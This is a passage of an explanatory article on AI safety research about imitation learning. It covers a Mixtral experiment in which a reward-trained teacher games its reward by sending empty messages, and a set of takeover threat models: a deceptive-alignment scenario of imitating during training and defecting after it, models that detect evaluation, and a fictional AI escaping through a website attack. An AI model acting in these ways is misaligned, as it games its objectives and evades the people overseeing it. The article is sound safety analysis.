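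The main theorem shows a worse problem. It concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible program and favours short ones. The imitator that asks when unsure does the same, but this predictor averages the programs' predictions. Suppose one program acts like the expert, and another acts like the expert until hail falls during a solar eclipse, then does whatever earns the most reward. If nobody has recorded hail during an eclipse, both programs fit the data equally well. The second is longer, but if its extra instructions take only 20 bits, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰ of the first's, or about a millionth.

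An agent trained on reward can therefore wait for a simple event that has never happened before and then switch to maximising reward, using roughly 20 bits in total. The actual number depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good plan, not on how careful the expert was. More data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows extremely slowly.

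They don't conclude that developers should measure distance differently. With a limit on total variation distance, another common measure, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the expert.

### The teacher who said nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, a public language model. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The team trained the teacher's side with reinforcement learning, and a second model set the reward by scoring how positive the student's replies sounded. They gave the teacher a fixed budget of divergence from the original Mixtral for the whole conversation, rather than a penalty. The budget was either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The one-in-a-million act would use 13.8 nats.

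When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and each counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The original model was unlikely to produce empty messages at first, so the first few used much of the 20 nats. After that, the original model would have predicted more of them anyway, so continuing used very little. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behaviour but couldn't keep it up as reliably.

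Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and picked the original model over the 10-nat teacher 85 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for 10 nats and rose for 20. Lowering the average divergence per token therefore didn't make behaviour more normal, and they advise developers to watch the total divergence instead.

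A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to settle on something the reference would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If so, the trained policy was further from people than from the model of people, as the theory predicts. But they didn't check this against Mixtral's training data, and text from the internet contains plenty of blank lines and broken formatting that no teacher intended.

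### How much the result proves

The theorem concerns a predictor that nobody can build, and Mixtral only loosely resembles it. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and say that the experiment supports part of their argument. It shows that reward training can steer a learned predictor into simple behaviour with only a small penalty, but not that the policies with the highest reward are generally simple, which the theorem also requires. Silence is simple, but it earned a high reward because of a quirk in this reward measure. The experiment also had only seven training runs, one of which the team discarded because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

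The practical warning still partly applies to current methods, because the calculation with one act and 20 bits doesn't assume ideal predictors. It assumes only that the reference gives a small probability to something the expert would never do, as every language model trained by log loss does.

A commenter on a summary of the paper by Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong suggested judging an output at several scales, so that a conversation would have to look normal in summary as well as token by token. A silent teacher would probably fail this test, though nobody in the discussion had tried it.

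The paper's remedy is to use as the reference the imitator that asks when unsure. As long as that imitator's guarantee holds, the penalty for an act the expert would never take is infinite again. Cohen and colleagues can't test this on a language model because the imitator is still impractical. They are reluctant to recommend a group of ordinary models as a substitute where failure could be catastrophic.

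They also expect some loss of ability. Any penalty that rules out radically inhuman behaviour may also rule out some of the best solutions, and they claim only that their method could lead to "decently-superhuman performance". Another LessWrong commenter doubted that imitation is the right limit. People can recognise a cure for malaria as a good result even if finding it takes steps they would never have thought of. An agent that avoids everything its experts might not do would have to stop and ask at each of those steps, and the experts might not know the answer.

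## Would a very capable imitator of humans be safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an AI trained only to imitate people, with no reward training, would probably not cause human extinction, even if it were far more capable than any imitator today. They also helped to design the imitator that asks when unsure, but this paper considers ordinary supervised learning without that safeguard and offers arguments instead of a theorem.

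### A takeover would be a bad imitation

Training pushes an imitator to be hard to tell apart from a person, and an advanced one will probably come close. A system that took total control of humanity and then let everyone die would differ from a person in two obvious ways, since no human has ever gained such control and very few would accept human extinction if they did.

Taking over the world might be the best way for an agent trained on reward to meet its training objective, but an imitator that did so would badly fail to meet its own. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts that imitation would lead to extinction needs to argue carefully for every step.

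The safety of a very capable imitator depends a lot on how closely it matches human behaviour. Even an excellent predictor can give a one-in-a-million chance, in each run, to something a person would never do. If that act were the start of a takeover, someone who inspected 1,000 runs would have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it, so neither a low loss nor a clean test can prove that the imitator is safe.

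Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. Most of them describe a component inside the imitator that could take over its behaviour.

### A component that decides what to think about

The oldest of these arguments concerns an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions, rather than an imitator of humans. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) responds to people who had told him that an oracle would need no goals. He argues that it needs them "in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose methods, acquire information and improve its own code.

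Cohen and Hutter argue that to predict a person very well, an imitator may need a component that directs the system's attention and has accurate prediction as its goal. That component might seek control over humanity and all its computers, because such control would help with that goal, as it would with most others.

They reply that a component needs a model of what its actions do in order to plan, and that two models would fit what it has observed. In the narrow model, a choice about attention changes the calculation, which changes the accuracy of the prediction. The wide model also includes the calculation's effects on the computer and the rest of the world. A calculation normally has no visible effect outside the computer before it finishes, so the narrow model explains everything the component has observed. The narrow model is also much simpler, so the component will probably learn it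 and have no reason to look for ways to influence the world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model requires additional machinery, even though the system must already understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on, to predict people. That knowledge covers only the choices the component actually makes. To plan, the component must also work out what would follow from choices it doesn't make, and it needs the additional machinery to connect those hypothetical choices to a model of the Earth.

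This reply works well for a network that reads a text and predicts the next word. It is weaker for a system that can search the web or run programs before it answers, because that system's choices have visible effects outside the calculation. Such a system would still learn from recordings of people using these tools, so it would have a human pattern to follow.

### Messages from a simulated universe

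Paul Christiano's argument, from his 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, concerns the ideal predictor that considers every possible program and favours short ones. Researchers call this preference the universal prior, or the Solomonoff prior. Some short programs simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules can produce very complicated patterns on a grid of cells.

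If intelligent beings evolved in such a universe, they might suspect that someone was using it to make predictions. They could then broadcast data that happened to match what people on Earth do, which would lead the predictor to rely on the program that contains them. At a well-chosen moment they could broadcast something else, and an imitator that relied on that program might output instructions for building an AI that serves the beings.

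Cohen and Hutter object that this explanation of the data is needlessly complicated. The beings would have to choose Earth from all the worlds worth influencing, and then choose the right place on Earth to copy. A program that picked a world and a place directly would face the same choices without needing any beings. If both explanations need L bits for these choices, their lengths are:

- direct: D + L, where D is the number of bits that describe the range of worlds
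- through the beings: B + L, where B is the number of bits that describe a universe whose inhabitants decide to broadcast from that range

L cancels out, so only the difference between B and D matters. If B were 30 bits larger than D, the beings' explanation would have about a billionth of the weight of the direct one. Cohen and Hutter think D is much smaller than B, but they don't calculate either.

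Christiano claims only that his argument might apply to the systems people will build. People also dispute whether the beings could understand the predictor well enough to influence it. In a discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant points out that understanding the predictor would have to take much less computing power than running it. Another replies that such gaps are common, because different algorithms for the same problem vary enormously in efficiency.

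Even if the beings did receive a little weight, they would affect a pure imitator only slightly, because an explanation with a billionth of the total weight can add at most a billionth to the probability of any action. Cohen and colleagues showed that reward training can make such unlikely behaviour common, which removes this protection.

### Planning without human limits

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a good imitator of human decisions should reproduce something like the planning behind them, but is unlikely to reproduce it exactly. For example, the imitator might learn to plan with no time limit when the person it imitates plans over a limited period. It might then seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal.

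In Cohen and Hutter's version of the objection, a learner that prefers simple rules may choose "achieve this goal in the best possible way" over "achieve this goal as a person would", because the first rule is simpler. They reply that the learner's rule has to fit all its data. No human has ever planned so thoroughly that they took over the world just to be sure of success, and even very careful human work is easy to distinguish from planning of that kind. A rule that copied people in most situations but planned perfectly in a few would be more complicated than one that always copied people.

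Everyday choices also reveal how far ahead someone plans. Suppose a machine costs £10 and saves £1 a day. A person who thinks only a week ahead won't buy it, while someone who thinks a month ahead will. A learner could use records of many such choices to estimate how far ahead the person plans, at least over the range that the choices cover.

A defender of Krueger could answer that neural networks learn gradually rather than by comparing finished explanations. Early in training, a network might learn to plan, and only later learn the limits of human planning, so for a while it would plan without those limits. During training, however, the program normally just compares the network's predictions with a recording, so the intermediate version would be dangerous mainly if somebody used it. Krueger himself notes that mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless and says he is very uncertain how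 much the problem matters.

### A model that continues a story

The argument that Cohen and Hutter attribute to Gwern Branwen comes from the short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (Branwen, 2022). In the story, an automated process has selected a system called HQU for earning reward on a huge range of tasks. HQU reads about a fictional AI called Clippy that takes over the world, notices that Clippy's history resembles its own, and assigns a 0.001 per cent probability to being Clippy. Since Clippy's reward would be enormous, HQU begins to act a little like Clippy. It then counts those actions as evidence that it is Clippy, the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe in imitators.

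This story depends largely on reward. If acting like Clippy would earn 10 million points for the real Clippy and nothing for anyone else, even a 0.001 per cent chance of being Clippy makes it worth 100 points on average. A pure imitator doesn't multiply probabilities by rewards, so a large reward doesn't make it more likely to produce an unlikely continuation.

Cohen and Hutter remove the reward and consider an imitator that treats its recent text as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues it. They think this would rarely happen unless someone deliberately gave it such an opening. Even then, the system would be imitating a human author, who can describe a takeover but doesn't know how to carry one out. The villain's actions wouldn't conquer the world even if the author connected their word processor to a computer terminal.

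A very capable imitator might still do some damage. HQU escapes through a standard attack on a badly written website, which many people could carry out. If an imitator wrote such a scene while its output was connected to a real computer, it could break into a real website. The reply is therefore a much stronger argument against the risk of extinction than against the risk of ordinary crime.

### Computing a plan and carrying it out

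In 2023, Yudkowsky made a shorter argument on Twitter. He argued that a system that can simulate a person doing mathematics, or working out how to reach a goal, must contain the ability to do these things. He said the part that plans would then discover that controlling people is the best way to reach its goals, and would do it. Cohen and Hutter dispute this second step.

A good predictor of planners almost certainly needs some ability to plan. Zhang and colleagues trained chess networks only to predict game records, and the networks learned to play well enough to beat most of the people in their data. But predicting people requires planning the way people do, and people often plan well but nearly always with less than full effort. Cohen and Hutter say nobody has justified the claim that simulating a planner that would use every resource it could reach also helps to predict people.

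They think a different mistake is more basic. A planning component needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. Suppose the imitator has to predict how the owner of a small company will get some computers made. The component receives the owner's goal, the keys she can press, and the effects of the emails and payments she can send with them. It returns a plan to write to a factory and pay the deposit.

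At this point, the plan is only a set of numbers in the computer's memory, and nobody has written to the factory. The rest of the network uses the plan to predict the owner's next keystroke. To act on its own behalf, the component would need to plan over different actions, such as writing particular values into the real computer's memory. Predicting the owner doesn't require it to consider those actions.

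This is probably the most convincing of the six replies, because it identifies a missing step and doesn't depend on which explanation is simpler. It is weaker once a developer lets the imitator act. If its predicted keystrokes go to a real keyboard, the factory does get an email. The system then carries out the kind of plan the owner would have made, so if the imitation is good, it is as safe as she is.

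A user can also use the planning ability for other purposes. For example, the reply does not rule out someone asking the imitator to continue the notes of a brilliant criminal. The system would base the plan on its model of such a person, and the user could carry it out.

### An imitator that only pretends

*Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that a system imitates well during training only as a means to some other goal. Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). According to Cohen and Hutter, the examples in that paper all involve agents trained on reward, and the paper claims only that deception could happen. Applied to an imitator, the argument is:

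1. Training produces a network with a planning component whose goal has nothing to do with imitation.
2. The component works out that it is running on a computer on Earth, and that training changes the network's weights to make its predictions match human behaviour.
3. It lets the network imitate people well during training, so that training has no reason to change the component.
4. When the network is in use and training has ended, the component pursues its own goal.

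This scenario threatens the main argument for safety. A deceptive imitator and an honest one could have the same loss on every recording, so training for accurate imitation wouldn't favour the honest one.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* adapts the argument to predictors. It suggests that some simple final goals would make accurate prediction useful as a means to them. A network with such a goal might stop predicting accurately once it expected no further penalty. The notes trace this danger to the kinds of simple solution that neural networks tend to learn. Hubinger and colleagues' examples don't include imitators, but the notes at least sketch how to fill that gap.

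Cohen and Hutter's more important objections concern the beliefs in step 2 and the self-protection in step 3.

To choose well, a component that helps to predict people only needs information about how its choices affect the current calculation. It can do this without believing that anything continues after the calculation ends, that its output will later affect the world, or that it is any particular part of the world, even though people naturally think of themselves as lasting, physical beings. If these beliefs bring no benefit in training, they make the deceptive network more complicated and therefore less likely.

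More recent evidence makes this objection less reassuring. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation LawZero, cites work in which AI systems detect that someone is evaluating them, or possibly training them, and adjust their behaviour. Leading systems also receive reward training, so this doesn't show that a pure imitator would do the same. But if a model is trained to predict text from the internet, its training text will include many descriptions of how companies train language models, and it will learn the facts in step 2. It is unclear whether any part of the model would use those facts to plan.

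The objection to step 3 concerns what training does to the component's weights. Let h be the network's prediction of the person, b the behaviour that the component would prefer, and g the component's decision about which to use. The output is

g × h + (1 − g) × b

During training, the component always sets g to 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that this takes no planning. A fixed value of 1 would give the same output, so training could reuse the component's weights for something helpful, such as spotting exceptions to the usual prediction.

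Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each update. If the shrinkage is 0.01 per cent, a weight that does nothing useful falls to 37 per cent of its original size after 10,000 updates and to less than 1 per cent after 50,000. If g started to fall as a result, the loss would push g back up, but it would not repair the component's plans for what to do after training.

The component might avoid this by sharing weights with the part that predicts people. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that identifies the subject of a picture and the artist of a piece of music. If its designers stop training it on music, it will gradually lose that ability, even though it still uses the same weights for pictures. They expect a component that only ever outputs "yes" to lose its other abilities similarly.

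This does not settle the matter. If small changes to the component's weights leave g at 1, the loss does not directly change them, so any decay depends on the shrinkage or on competition for the same weights. Training would also preserve planning skills that the network needs to predict people, and Yudkowsky argues that it does need them. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their reply depends on the network's design and is not a "knockdown argument". Their reply makes deceptive imitators seem less likely, but measuring how much less would require experiments on very capable pure imitators.

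### Predicting people can be harder than being one

So far, the target of training has been human ability. Predicting text can require more than that, because the writer may have known things that aren't in the preceding words.

Suppose a web page gives a 600-digit number and then the two 300-digit prime numbers that multiply to make it. The author chose the primes first, and a computer multiplied them in a fraction of a second. The page shows the product first, so a predictor has to factor it to work out the primes, and nobody has published a practical way to do that on ordinary computers. A predictor that could do it would reduce its log loss on this page by nearly 1,000 bits.

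The same thing happens in less artificial cases. A chemist describes an experiment and then reports the temperature she read from a thermometer. To predict the temperature from the description, a system might need to understand the reaction better than she does. The loss therefore continues to reward greater knowledge even after the system's writing is indistinguishable from a person's.

This is consistent with the argument that an accurate imitator has a human-like target, since the system would still write what a chemist would plausibly write. But it might correctly report the results of experiments that nobody had carried out, which no chemist could do. A perfect predictor of human text could therefore combine human motives with knowledge that no human has. The LawZero paper warns that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous.

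### Would people do it if they could?

People may have failed to take over the world because they lacked the ability rather than the desire. A commenter named Matthew raised this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Grilo (2024) had posted an early version of the paper. He agrees that imitation is probably safe, but mainly because he doubts that it will produce systems with godlike powers. He thinks history offers no evidence about what a person would do with such powers.

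In the same forum discussion, a defender of the paper replied that few people want anything like that much power. The defender argued that someone who suddenly got $10 million would have little reason to take large risks to reach $10 trillion, and that people gain power gradually, so a good imitator would too. Matthew answered that people gain power gradually because they have no faster way. He expected that at least 10 per cent of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could get it and keep control of it.

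The dispute matters more for a system trained on many people's behaviour. Suppose 10 per cent of people would seize control if they could, and ten imitators each get the chance. If each acts like a person chosen independently at random, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will seize control.

Matthew and his opponent agree that very few people would want humanity to die out, so the objection doesn't refute that part of Cohen and Hutter's argument. Their conclusion about extinction can be right even if people are less restrained about power than Cohen and Hutter suggest, but that would do little to rule out a permanent dictatorship.

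We also have no record of how a person would behave in many of the situations an advanced system might face. Nobody has been one of a thousand copies, for example, or thought 50 times faster than everyone else. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Training can't check whether an imitator would behave as a person would in such situations, and the failures of cloned policies on unfamiliar roads are a reason not to assume that it would.

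Carlsmith suggests in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an imitator may not need to copy humans exactly to be safe. He accepts that current methods may produce systems with strange motives, but argues that safety depends mostly on whether they reject opportunities to go rogue. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it sometimes makes mistakes no person would make. Similarly, an imitator could differ from a person in many ways and still be safe if it had learned to refuse the dangerous options it actually encounters.

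But Carlsmith also thinks strange motives make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to stop systems smarter than people from seeking power. His argument lowers the standard an imitator has to meet, but it doesn't show that training will produce an imitator that meets it.

### A thousand copies at fifty times the speed

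Suppose an imitator works exactly like a competent office worker, but 50 times as fast and around the clock. Each day it does 150 eight-hour days of work, and a thousand copies do about 600 working years of work. Even if each copy is a perfect imitation, no human has ever been able to do this much work in a day.

The historical premise is true of individuals, none of whom has controlled humanity, but organised groups have taken over whole countries. Copies of one system might agree on a plan more easily than people do, and the copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. On the other hand, many developers would probably have imitators, and the defender on the forum argues that new technology has usually spread through the economy instead of giving one owner total control.

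An imitator of humans could cause harm without taking over. An imitator of a fraudster could write convincing messages to far more victims than the fraudster could, and an imitator of a loyal employee might carry out an employer's illegal orders. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to rule out such harms.

Matthew also raises a slower danger. If AI systems come to do most of the world's work, people might lose influence to them as hunter-gatherers lost it to industrial societies. His opponent compares this to the situation of people born before 1960, whose share of the world's resources is shrinking without putting them in great danger. Matthew replies that younger people can still hurt older ones, for instance by voting to cut medical spending. Whether or not the loss of influence would be dangerous, humanity could gradually lose control even if every imitator behaved like an ordinary person.

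### Which systems does the argument cover?

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to systems that only imitate. They consider agents that plan over the long term to maximise reward a serious threat, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without restricting imitators in the same way. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that all the leading language models were reinforcement learning agents, and the leading systems of 2026 also receive reward training. The argument therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained on human text, not to the finished products.

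Developers have a practical reason to go beyond imitation, because people keep learning and a network trained to imitate them may not. Suppose someone recorded AlphaZero's games at every stage of its training up to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and trained a network to imitate this progress. The network probably could not continue to 3500 by itself with fixed weights, because AlphaZero improved by repeatedly updating its own. An optimist might answer that a language model could write out positions, examine possible moves and revise its evaluations as it went along.

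The same question arises about imitating a scientist who spends years working out a new theory. If an imitator can reproduce that kind of learning, it could make discoveries while remaining a pure imitator. Otherwise, developers will probably add a method of continual learning. If that method uses reward, starting from good human behaviour would no longer guarantee good behaviour later. For example, a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who were kind to the ghosts would soon stop being kind if further training rewarded only the score.

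A system can be a pure imitator without imitating people. The distilled models that learned mathematics from DeepSeek's R1, for example, copied a teacher trained on reward. Because the behaviour such a model copies isn't human, the fact that no human has ever done something is no reason to expect that the model won't do it. Regulators who wanted to exempt imitators would have to consider what the systems imitate as well as how they were trained.
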